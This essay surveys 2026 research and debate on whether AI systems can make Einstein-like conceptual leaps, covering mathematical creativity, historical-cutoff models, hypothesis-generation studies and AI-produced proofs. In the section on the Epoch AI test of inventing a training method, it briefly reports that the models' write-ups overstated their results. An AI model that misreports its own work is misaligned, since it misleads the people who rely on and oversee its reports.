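Balani and Panda cite an experiment by Ahmed Gamal Eldin in which a Llama model with 70 billion weights correctly answered every question that asked for established results, but only 17 per cent of those that required extrapolation. Its entropy differed by only 0.011 between the two groups, so it was about as confident on the questions it mostly got wrong as on those it got right. This is a serious calibration fault in an older model. A better-calibrated model would be less confident when it was likely to be wrong, but it might still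 not produce a new axiom.

The theorem therefore shows nothing about discovery. The criterion is also flawed, since no reasoner can spend energy in proportion to its distance from the truth without already knowing the truth. Planck could see only the gap between a formula and some measurements. An AI agent that runs a calculation, sees it fail and tries again also spends more energy because of its mistakes. Several models in *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong* gave up their usual answer without any physical penalty. Balani and Panda propose hardware whose energy use would rise with its prediction errors. They accept that their case would be weaker if this hardware improved a system's calibration but not its hypotheses.

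Their history is doubtful too, and their paper includes a note that a new historical account of Planck is outside the writer's expertise. Until the autumn of 1900 Planck defended a radiation law proposed by Wilhelm Wien, which predicts no infinite energy. On 7 October Heinrich Rubens told him that it disagreed with measurements that he and Ferdinand Kurlbaum had made in the far infrared, at the low-frequency end of the spectrum. Planck found a better formula that evening. For an oscillator of frequency ν at temperature *T*, the two laws imply these average energies, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant:

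| Law | Average energy |
|---|---|
| Wien | *h*ν e^(−*h*ν/*kT*) |
| Planck | *h*ν / (e^(*h*ν/*kT*) − 1) |

Wien's law gives only a quarter of the energy that Planck's law does at 1,000 kelvin and 51.2 micrometres, one of the wavelengths that Rubens and Kurlbaum used. The two laws are almost identical at high frequencies, where the ultraviolet catastrophe would occur.

The infinite energy follows from a different assumption, that every oscillator has an average energy of *kT* whatever its frequency. Lord Rayleigh had published a similar argument in June 1900, but Planck did not cite it that year. Paul Ehrenfest coined the phrase "ultraviolet catastrophe" only in 1911. The historian Martin Klein argued in 1962 that the catastrophe had played no part in Planck's discovery, and many historians agree.

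Planck then spent about two months looking for a reason why his formula worked. He borrowed Ludwig Boltzmann's method of counting the ways to distribute energy, which requires the energy to come in pieces. For example, two oscillators can share three pieces in four ways, but a continuous quantity in infinitely many. Planck later called the step "an act of desperation". His formula already fitted the data, and he was desperate to explain it. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1978 that Planck had divided the energy only to count these ways, and that Einstein and Ehrenfest were the first to say, in 1906, that an oscillator's energy must be a whole number of pieces.

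Planck had excellent measurements and began by fitting a formula to them, although Balani and Panda write that "there was no dataset to compress". His work combined something close to induction with a later jump to an explanation, and the error that prompted it was finite. Balani and Panda's objection to Zahavy still holds. Zahavy's argument should apply to Planck because he was a physicist, but nothing in the record suggests that he imagined a bodily sensation.

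### Four routes to new mathematics

Zahavy had left open what the jump would look like in mathematics. Silvère Gangloff of the University of Ostrava took up that question on 18 August, in *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity*. He accepts that new axioms and concepts need something beyond deduction and induction, but rejects the idea that it is a single ability. He describes four routes, without claiming that the list is complete.

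| Route | Example | What Gangloff expects of current AI |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a practice into a mathematical object | In 1936 Alan Turing modelled a clerk who calculates by following rules | It can judge a proposed model by its results, but not pick the practice |
| Borrowing a concept from science | Andrei Kolmogorov and Yakov Sinai brought entropy into the study of abstract systems | Perhaps possible with world models |
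| Solving a particular problem | Évariste Galois used groups to explain which equations have solutions in radicals | It can find examples and counterexamples, but not a new organising theory |
| Connecting distant fields | In 2021 a trained model found a link between two kinds of measurements on knots | It can spot a link between known quantities, but not build a missing one |

The entropy example shows how a borrowed concept can help solve a problem. In the 1950s, mathematicians wanted to know when one endless random sequence can be recoded as another without losing anything. Rolls of a fair four-sided die have an entropy of 2 bits each, as do rolls of a lopsided five-sided die that shows one face half the time and each of the others an eighth of the time. Tosses of a fair coin have 1 bit each. Kolmogorov and Sinai showed that no such code exists between sequences with different entropies,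 so coin tosses can't be recoded as rolls of either die. In 1970, Donald Ornstein proved that equal entropy is enough for a code to exist, so rolls of one die can be recoded as rolls of the other.

Gangloff thinks an AI system could find concepts like entropy by repeatedly changing a simulated physical system and noticing which quantities stay constant or change in only one direction. This is the part of his paper closest to Zahavy's proposal. But Kolmogorov drew on Claude Shannon's theory of communication, in which entropy was already a mathematical quantity, so reading may be enough in this case, without experiments on a simulation.

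Gangloff also distinguishes conjectures that people reach by noticing a pattern from those they adopt because a proof would give them another result they want. In the 1980s, Gerhard Frey built a curve from a hypothetical counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem. The curve would lack a property called modularity, so proving that every curve of its kind is modular would show that no counterexample exists. Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor, completed the proof in 1995. An AI system can already work backwards from a goal through known lemmas, but Gangloff doubts that one could have thought of Frey's curve.

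Each time, Gangloff explains that current systems recombine moves they have learned and search among candidates of a type that somebody has specified, so they can't invent the type themselves. He presents this as a conjecture based on the results so far and calls it "a bet that could lose". A reviewer of Zahavy's paper had suggested that the right prompt might draw out the missing ability in current systems. Gangloff answers that prompting only combines what is already there.

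People can describe most inventions as recombinations afterwards. Mathematicians had studied permutations of an equation's roots for decades before Galois collected them into groups. Gangloff concedes that every new definition uses existing pieces, but suggests that a genuinely new concept is usually short and leads to results that nobody could prove before. By that standard, nobody can tell whether an AI system has invented a concept until other people have used it for some time.

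In May 2026, an AI system refuted a conjecture by Paul Erdős that had stood for 80 years. According to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (*Science and Technology Daily*, 2026), the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan, who worked on the orbit experiment with Vafa, called this a real conceptual advance. He said the system had introduced small new abstractions on the way to its answer, although it also drew on ideas in the existing literature. The result is a borderline case for Gangloff's view, because he expects AI to find counterexamples but thinks it can't produce new abstractions, even small ones.

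### Collins on communities and new words

The sociologist Harry Collins, who has studied gravitational-wave physicists for decades, looks for the missing ability in groups of people. He wrote *LLMs can't do frontier science because they can't invent new language* a few days after OpenAI announced that one of its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. He accepts that computers can make discoveries in closed spaces, such as protein folding, where the rules are fixed or people have already cleaned the data.

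He contrasts this with deciding what counts as data. In the 1980s, a program called BACON rediscovered Kepler's laws, including that the cube of a planet's distance from the Sun is proportional to the square of its period. If Earth's distance and period are both set to 1, Mars has a distance of 1.524 and a period of 1.881, and 1.524³ and 1.881² are both about 3.54. A program can easily find this relation once someone has given it the distances and periods. Kepler had to work out the distances from sightings made on a moving Earth and decide which discrepancies mattered.

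Collins argues that this kind of intelligence belongs to communities rather than individual brains, much as the English language belongs to the people who speak it. Scientists at a frontier have to work together to invent language for things nobody foresaw. LLMs learn to imitate members of the community from what those members have written. In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse*, Collins and Thorne (2026) compare this with how physicists in a 2014 study explained their decision to ignore a fringe paper on gravitational waves. The physicists relied on tacit knowledge that they shared mostly by talking, and little of it reaches the written record.

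Collins is chiefly concerned with E, the experience in Einstein's cycle. A community has to agree on what it has experienced before anyone can jump from that experience, and Einstein's fourth point, about matching concepts to experience, raises a similar problem. Collins also avoids a weakness in Zahavy's use of the Chinese Room, because he says he doesn't care whether a machine is conscious as long as it behaves like a competent member of the group.

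His argument fits some discoveries better than others. Einstein was working outside any university when he stated the equivalence principle, though he had friends to argue with and journals to read. He stated it in words every physicist knew, such as "acceleration" and "gravitational field", and the new vocabulary of curved spacetime came years later. The argument also doesn't show that language models are permanently excluded. A model that took part in a laboratory's meetings for a year would have access to conversations that now go unrecorded, and the researchers might adopt a word it coined.

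Models have also become good at solving physics problems whose answers are unpublished. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a benchmark that the physicist Suvrat Raju built from colleagues' unpublished results. Each problem would take a leading specialist about a day, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90 per cent of them. Collins could answer that these are closed spaces, because physicists had already posed each question and knew what an answer should look like. But if a closed space can include a day of original research, the part of science he reserves for people is smaller than BACON would suggest.

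### Human judgement at every arrow

Abdulkadir Celik and Bashir Al-Hashimi, two British engineering researchers, leave open whether a machine can jump. In *The Socratic PAUSE* they argue that AI has sped up generating ideas far more than justifying them, and they attach questions for a human researcher to each arrow of Einstein's diagram. They also add an arrow for induction from E to a new point, R, for regularities. Unlike Zahavy's version, theirs has a place for the part that the equal fall of all bodies played in Einstein's work.

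Celik and Al-Hashimi worry that confidence can grow without evidence. A researcher suggests a premise, the model elaborates on it, and she puts the elaboration into her next prompt as if it were established. After a long exchange she may no longer know which ideas came from a paper and which from the model. They recommend that she stop before a suggestion becomes the basis for a method, a claim or a publication, and go through five steps whose initials spell PAUSE. Applied to Farmer's episode, the steps might look like this:

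1. **Pin down the claim.** The mathematics of memory and of lensing is equivalent for ℓ = 2 and above. The claim does not imply a shared physical cause.
2. **Ask and challenge.** A single ℓ for which the two multipliers had a different ratio would refute it.
3. **Uncover assumptions and alternatives.** Claude may have recognised notation that both fields use, or an earlier session may have contained a hint.
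4. **Scrutinise the evidence.** Someone outside the project repeats the algebra with other software.
5. **Exercise judgement.** The researcher accepts the equivalence for use in calculations if the algebra holds, and defers any conclusion about whether the model made a jump.

Their paper is strongest on the difference between a valid proof and a justified belief. In November an AI proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers, appeared as about 17 million lines of Lean code. Independent researchers could run the check within hours, but they expect that understanding the proof may take years. Lean confirms that the conclusion follows from the formal statement, but people still have to judge whether that statement expresses the problem they meant. Einstein's remark about the concept "dog" applies here too, because no further proof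 can make that judgment for them.

Celik and Al-Hashimi say less about why the judgement must always be human. They argue that AI can't give the final justification for its own claims and that agreement among models is not independent verification. But a person who checks her own idea has a similar problem, and scientists deal with it by asking somebody else. Celik and Al-Hashimi also haven't tested the protocol. They propose a trial that would compare researchers who use PAUSE with others who use a generic checklist, work without restrictions or wait for the same length of time. The trial would measure which group is least likely to carry forward a planted false premise.

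## 2026: tests of whether AI systems can make the jump

Farmer's evidence that a language model can jump came from a single session. In the same month, August 2026, Dai Shi, Xiaoyu Li and José Miguel Hernández-Lobato published *When the Canonical Completion Is Wrong*. The paper reports a controlled test of whether fourteen models can give up their default answer when the rules of a problem exclude it.

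### An answer that the rules exclude

Their smallest problem describes a signal pipeline with three stages, which have the nonsense names NARV, QUILB and SORM. NARV and SORM have one state each, and the model has to design QUILB, the stage between them. A step called dax carries the NARV state to a QUILB state, rell carries every QUILB state to SORM, and fen rearranges the QUILB states among themselves. Every design has to obey three rules:

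- Running dax and then fen gives the same state as running dax alone.
- Running fen and then rell gives the same result as running rell alone.
- Running fen twice puts every state back where it started.

The simplest design gives QUILB a single state, so that fen does nothing. This is the default, which the researchers compute with a construction from category theory called a Kan extension. They then exclude it with two requirements: QUILB may have at most three states, and fen must change something. A solver can now reason as follows:

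1. dax leads to some QUILB state, *p*. By the first rule, fen leaves *p* alone.
2. fen must therefore move another state, *q*.
3. Running fen twice puts *q* back, so fen must swap *q* with a third state, *r*.
4. These three states use up the limit, so only one design is correct, apart from the names of the states.

A random guess among the 25 possible designs with up to four states would have a 3 in 25 chance of being correct, because any of three states can serve as *p*. The full set of 259 problems includes longer chains of hidden stages, and a random guess on the hardest problem has about a six in ten billion chance of being correct.

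The researchers also gave each model the problems without the excluding requirements, to check whether it had the default they had computed. The table shows results for six of the fourteen models on the basic chain problems.

| Model | Gave the default when nothing excluded it | Gave the correct answer when the rules excluded the default |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 98% |
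| GPT-5.6 Luna Pro | 97% | 95% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 78% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64% | 71% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 1% |

The first three models together solved 159 of 162 problems in the main trials. They also passed all 54 control trials, in which a different requirement made the default the only correct answer, so they had not just learned to avoid simple designs.

Across all runs, the fourteen models gave the default only once in 13,300 answers to problems that excluded it. This doesn't show that they solved the problems, because a model can avoid the default by giving some other wrong answer. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the only two models that answered without writing out their reasoning, broke a rule in 2,385 of 2,416 answers. The reasoning models seldom broke a rule but often ran out of tokens. When Shi and colleagues raised the limit from 12,000 to 18,000 tokens for four of them,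 correct answers rose from 177 to 353 out of 432.

The models passed a test of deduction by Zahavy's definitions, because the requirements imply the answer. The researchers supplied those requirements and the form of the answer, and they acknowledge that inventing either is a separate problem. A simple program that tries every design solved each of the six smaller chain problems in about two seconds.

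Giving up a default is still a useful skill. Einstein assumed that space around a body at rest stays flat, and when this conflicted with the curvature equations in his notebook, he made the mistake at an important moment of giving up the equations instead of the assumption. A model that is good at dropping defaults that have been ruled out might have kept the equations, if somebody had stated the conflict as explicitly as the requirements for QUILB.

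The researchers also describe two later steps they have not yet tested. If QUILB is allowed four states, the observations fit both the three-state design and one with an extra state that fen leaves unchanged. Choosing between them requires a further observation, as when several theories fit the same facts in Einstein's account. In another example, a design that was acceptable at first makes a later requirement impossible to meet. To test whether a model can recover, researchers would have to let it reconsider its earlier choice.

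### A cutoff in 1911

Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a test of the whole discovery at an AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he suggested training an AI system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at something like general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said. He uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean a system with all the cognitive abilities people have.

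The cutoff year affects what the test would measure. By the end of 1911 Einstein had published the equivalence principle and used it to predict the bending of starlight, so a model with Hassabis's cutoff could have read about the step that Zahavy calls the jump. It would still have to describe gravity with a metric and find the field equations, but Zahavy counts most of that work as deduction. A test of the jump itself needs a cutoff before about the end of 1907, when Einstein published the principle.

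A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅's *给 AI 一个 1901 年的世界，它能发明相对论吗？* (2026), discusses a version of the test with a 1901 cutoff and special relativity as the goal. Its writer is sure a model would fail. Physicists then believed light travels through a medium called the ether, and a model trained on their papers would take the ether for granted and propose new versions of it. The writer thinks the model would not question absolute time, because nobody had treated that as an assumption to test.

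Henri Poincaré had already argued, in an 1898 essay on the measurement of time, that people have no direct intuition of whether two distant events are simultaneous. The training data of a model with a 1901 cutoff could have included that essay. The writer's other objection is harder to answer. Even if the model included "there is no ether" in a list of thirty explanations, it would still have to identify that one as worth years of work.

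*The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, *Communications of the ACM*, May 2026) proposes a broader test, in which an AI system would try to rediscover known breakthroughs such as evolution or quantum mechanics. The system could request experiments, and people would give it the results of those that were possible when the original discovery was made. It could then check its ideas against experience, which a model that has only a fixed collection of texts cannot do.

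### Models that have read only old text

Several groups have built historical-cutoff models. *Science and Technology Daily* describes two of them in its summary of a report in *Nature*. Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, trained Machina Mirabilis only on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it the thought experiment about the lift and observations such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal.

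In one answer, the model suggested that light breaks up into a large number of separate pulses. This resembles Einstein's proposal of 1905, but Einstein also stated how much energy each packet of light carries. For light of frequency ν it is *h*ν, so an electron can leave the metal with an energy of at most

*h*ν − *W*,

where *W* is the energy it needs to escape. For sodium, *W* is about 2.3 electronvolts. A packet of violet light with a wavelength of 400 nanometres carries 3.1 electronvolts, which leaves the electron with 0.8. A packet of orange light at 600 nanometres carries only 2.1, so orange light should release no electrons however bright it is. Nobody could deduce this from the model's pulses, because it did not connect their energy to the colour of the light. It had produced something like an axiom (A) without enough content to yield a statement (S) that anyone could check.

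Machina Mirabilis failed in most other cases and mainly imitated the wording of old physics books. It failed with the lift even though Hla had already done the first of Zahavy's two stages, imagining the observation, and the model only had to explain it. This result is consistent with Zahavy's view of language models, but the model was trained on far less text than current ones.

The 1930-cutoff model, talkie, has 13 billion weights and learned from 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, according to *Introducing talkie* (2026) by its developers Nick Levine, David Duvenaud and Alec Radford. One of their research questions, as Willison notes, is Hassabis's question about general relativity. Researchers can't use talkie to answer it, because newspapers and books had been explaining Einstein's theory for a decade before the model's cutoff. They could instead test talkie on an idea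 from after 1930, such as Alan Turing's 1936 model of a clerk who calculates by rules, which Gangloff regards as beyond current AI.

Before drawing conclusions from a success, researchers would have to rule out leakage of text from after the cutoff into the training data. Libraries sometimes record the wrong date for a book, and a new edition of an old book may contain a modern introduction. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, the developers found that talkie could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s correctly. Very little later text may be enough for that. If one token in a million came from after the cutoff, talkie's training data would contain 260,000 such tokens, about as much text as two novels.

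The developers also measured how surprising the model found short descriptions of historical events. According to a passage quoted in Boing Boing's *Talkie is an AI language model trained only on pre-1931 texts*, surprise rose for events after the cutoff, most clearly for the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. This suggests that the model had read little about those decades. But the result is an average over many events, and a single leaked page about a discovery would be enough to spoil a test of that discovery.

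A cutoff also sets only the latest date of the training text, so a model may answer as if it were an earlier year. When asked for the current president of the United States, talkie may name Herbert Hoover, who held office in 1930. Res Obscura's *Are "Vintage LLMs" the start of a new humanistic field?* quotes another answer that names Mr Buchanan as president and Mr Lincoln as his expected successor, which was true in the winter of 1860. A model of this kind may also mix abandoned physical theories with current ones, whereas a physicist in 1907 knew which theories in his library his colleagues had abandoned.

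Researchers will also have trouble learning much from failures, because so little old text exists. Trip Venturella trained Mr. Chatterbox on 28,035 Victorian books, which contained only 2.93 billion tokens (Willison, 2026, *Mr. Chatterbox is a (weak) Victorian-era ethically trained model*). Talkie had almost ninety times as many, but developers train today's leading models on trillions. Much of what Einstein used was also not in English. He published the equivalence principle in German, and the geometry that Grossmann showed him came largely from German, French and Italian papers.

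Training a historical model to reason is also difficult, because developers usually improve reasoning with modern problems, which would bring modern ideas into the model. For the chat version of talkie, Levine and colleagues avoided this by taking questions and answers from reference works published before 1931, according to Willison (2026). A model trained this way may answer fluently without having learned to work through a long problem. In the test by Shi and colleagues, the two models that answered without written reasoning almost always failed, although they had been trained on a great deal of modern text.

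Another approach is to disguise a discovery. In *AInstein*, Mishra, Sahu and colleagues rewrite known technical solutions as conceptual puzzles without the usual terms and ask models to rediscover the solutions. This lets them test a strong model. But whoever writes the puzzle knows the solution, and may give away the hardest part by choosing which facts to include.

### Inventing a training method

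Researchers can avoid both problems for a while by using a discovery made after a current model's training data ended. The research group Epoch AI did this in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026). It asked two models to invent an AI training method that would work as well as a recent human-invented one they had not seen, and let them spend thousands of dollars on experiments.

GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain over the ordinary method, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. If the ordinary method scored 60 on a test and the human method 70, the equivalent scores would be 61.5 and 60.2. Two newer models did better without fully solving the task, but they already knew of the human method, so the task did not test their ability to invent it.

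This test comes closer than the others to covering the whole cycle. The models had to think of a method, work out how to implement it, run it and learn from the result. They also had plenty of data and quick feedback, which Einstein lacked. Their failure suggests they have trouble finding new ideas even under good conditions, although we can't tell from a score whether a model had a poor idea or carried out a good one badly.

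Epoch AI also found that the models' write-ups overstated their results, which is a fault in verification. A scientist who wrongly believes her method works will stop looking for a better one, so this weakness could keep a system from completing the cycle even if it could jump.

The goal of this experiment was to find a better training method, not a new explanation. A person can improve a recipe without a theory of cooking. The result therefore bears on Zahavy's thesis only if inventing a training method requires the same ability as proposing an axiom of physics, which nobody has shown.

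### Orbits without a law of gravity

Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction, but the orbit experiment by Vafa, Mullainathan and colleagues casts doubt on this too. According to *Science and Technology Daily*, their model predicted orbits well but produced a different, incorrect law of gravity for each planetary system.

A simple example illustrates how a learner can be accurate in each system and still miss the law. Suppose that one system has planets at distances of 1 and 2 from their star. By Newton's law, the star's pull is 1 at the first distance and 0.25 at the second. The straight line

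pull = 1 − 0.75(*r* − 1)

fits both exactly. A second system has planets at distances of 2 and 4, where the pull is 0.25 and 0.0625, and a flatter straight line fits these. Each line is perfect for its own system, but the first line gives −1.25 at a distance of 4, which would mean that the star pushes the planet away. The formula 1/*r*² fits all the planets. A learner that is rewarded only for accuracy within each system has no reason to prefer it.

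Mullainathan therefore wants researchers to judge AI systems by the simplicity of their theories and how much they explain, as well as by the accuracy of their predictions. Einstein drew much the same distinction with his two standards, external confirmation and inner perfection.

The experiment doesn't show that a model could never find the law. According to MIT, Vafa said his team asked whether AI models had gotten from good predictions to an understanding of the world ("have they done it so far?"), not whether they can. The experiment also raises a problem for Zahavy's remedy, because a simulator such as Genie learns by predicting what comes next, and it too might be accurate in each familiar scene without having one consistent set of laws.

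### What 6,749 scientists thought of AI hypotheses

*Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), the largest of the year's studies, used 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and the social sciences. A language model extracted from each preprint the puzzle that the scientists had set out to solve, some background and their hypotheses. The researchers then gave 26 AI models the puzzle and background, but not the hypotheses, and asked for new ones.

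They sent five of the results to each preprint's authors, who rated them for novelty, feasibility, the probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt them. In all, 6,749 scientists returned 25,139 sets of ratings. Models that reason before answering produced a wider range of ideas than ordinary chat models, whose suggestions were often similar.

All the models were less likely than the scientists to propose a null hypothesis, a claim that there is no effect, relationship or difference. Bao and colleagues attribute this to the fact that researchers seldom publish null results. Researchers in a laboratory may know that a treatment doesn't work because three students have tried it, but a model can't learn from experiments that nobody wrote up.

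The shortage matters for physics too, though the researchers did not make this connection. Under Einstein's equivalence principle, two situations are the same in that no local experiment can distinguish the accelerating box from the one at rest in a gravitational field. Similarly, under special relativity no experiment can show who is really at rest, and under the laws of thermodynamics no one can build a perpetual motion machine. A system that rarely suggests that two things are the same will rarely suggest a principle of this kind. But most null hypotheses are much more modest than these principles, so the survey does not show how well a model would do with a physical principle.

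Ratings are also a poor way to recognise a jump. The scientists preferred ideas that resembled their own, and their willingness to adopt a hypothesis depended more than twice as much on its probability as on its novelty. Max Planck is said to have advised Einstein in 1913 not to work on gravity, because he would not succeed and nobody would believe him if he did. Planck might have given the project a low score if he had been asked to rate it.

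Replacing the scientists with AI judges did not work well, because the judges' ratings correlated only weakly with the scientists' ratings (a coefficient of at most 0.35, where 1 would be perfect agreement). The study left out arXiv, the main preprint server for physics, partly because most papers there do not test hypotheses in the usual way.

*AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration* (2026) estimates the likely impact of AI-generated ideas from the citations of similar papers, rather than from people's opinions of them. The ideas scored 0.387 on average, compared with 0.492 for papers in which people had followed up the same earlier work. The difference was significant in all of the twelve fields except mathematics. But the estimate is rough. For human papers, it had a correlation of only 0.155 with the citations they actually received, and a truly new idea may have no similar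 papers.

### New constructions under old axioms

AI systems have been far more successful at mathematics and at physics problems with known answers. The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026) describes a study in which researchers from Yale and elsewhere examined 250 answers that benchmarks had marked wrong. Only 12 contained real physics errors. After the researchers corrected the tests, scores as low as 30 per cent rose to as much as 94 per cent. These problems test the deductive stage, about which Zahavy was already optimistic.

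The mathematics goes further, because some of it required inventing something. One example is the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. Suppose that two polynomial formulas turn the coordinates *x* and *y* into

*X* = *x* + *y*² and *Y* = *y*.

Polynomials can also undo the change, since *y* = *Y* and *x* = *X* − *Y*². The Jacobian determinant measures how much such formulas stretch small areas, and here it is 1 everywhere. The conjecture is that, in any number of dimensions, polynomials can undo such a change whenever the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere. 爱范儿 reports that Anthropic's Fable 5 helped a mathematician find a short counterexample in 2026. Others can check it with algebra, by calculating the determinant and finding two points that the formulas send to the same place.

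A counterexample is a new object, but mathematicians already knew what kind of object would refute the conjecture. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released on 6 October 2026 with a version in Lean, is a better candidate for a jump. This conjecture concerns a colouring puzzle on a network of points, where every line has a rule that determines the colour at one end from the colour at the other.

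If all the rules can hold together, the puzzle is easy. A solver tries each colour for one point and follows the rules from there. In 2002 the computer scientist Subhash Khot conjectured that the puzzle becomes very hard when nearly all the rules, but not all, can hold. Under his conjecture, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network in which 99 per cent of the rules can hold from one in which at most 1 per cent can. A fast method for an NP-hard problem would give fast methods for a huge class of other problems that computer scientists believe to be hard.

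The conjecture has consequences for many practical problems. One is dividing the points of a network into two groups so that as many lines as possible run between the groups. A method from the 1990s always achieves at least 87.8 per cent of the best possible number. The proof of the conjecture means that guaranteeing even slightly more is NP-hard.

Scott Aaronson reports in *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026) that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In a hardness proof, a construction normally translates every instance of a problem already known to be hard into an instance of the new problem. If the original instance has a solution, nearly all the colouring rules can hold, and if it has none, hardly any can. Others can check that a proposed translation works, but the axioms of mathematics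 don't specify which one to try.

On Einstein's diagram, the proof still belongs between A and S, because OpenAI's system derived a conjecture Khot had stated 24 years earlier, without changing the axioms. Hassabis makes the same distinction. According to heise online's *Google DeepMind CEO*, he thinks solving a conjecture is not enough and wants AI to produce groundbreaking conjectures of its own.

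By that standard, it was Khot who made the jump. Computer scientists had long failed to improve certain approximate methods, and later work showed that his conjecture, if true, would explain many of those failures. Peirce described this pattern as abduction. Khot also gave other researchers a concept that they used for two decades before anyone knew whether the conjecture was true.

The new construction weakens one argument that language models can't make the jump, which is that they only recombine what they have read. But by Gangloff's standard, a new concept has to lead to results that nobody could prove before, and it is too early to say how many this construction will yield.

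Aaronson also reports AI-generated methods for multiplying whole numbers in slightly fewer than *n* log *n* steps, where *n* is the number of digits. The mathematician David Harvey noted that *n* log *n* was widely believed to be the best possible. A model that only followed the consensus would have had no reason to look for a faster method, so this result weakens the argument that a model must accept what its training text accepts. In this respect, it is a better reply to the objection about the ether than the historical-cutoff models are.

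These systems can test a proposed step in a proof against fixed rules, often within seconds, and discard it if it fails. Einstein had no such check in 1907. Physicists have to test an axiom through its consequences for experience, and Einstein had to decide for himself whether the equivalence principle was worth keeping, decades before Pound and Rebka tested its prediction for the frequency of light.
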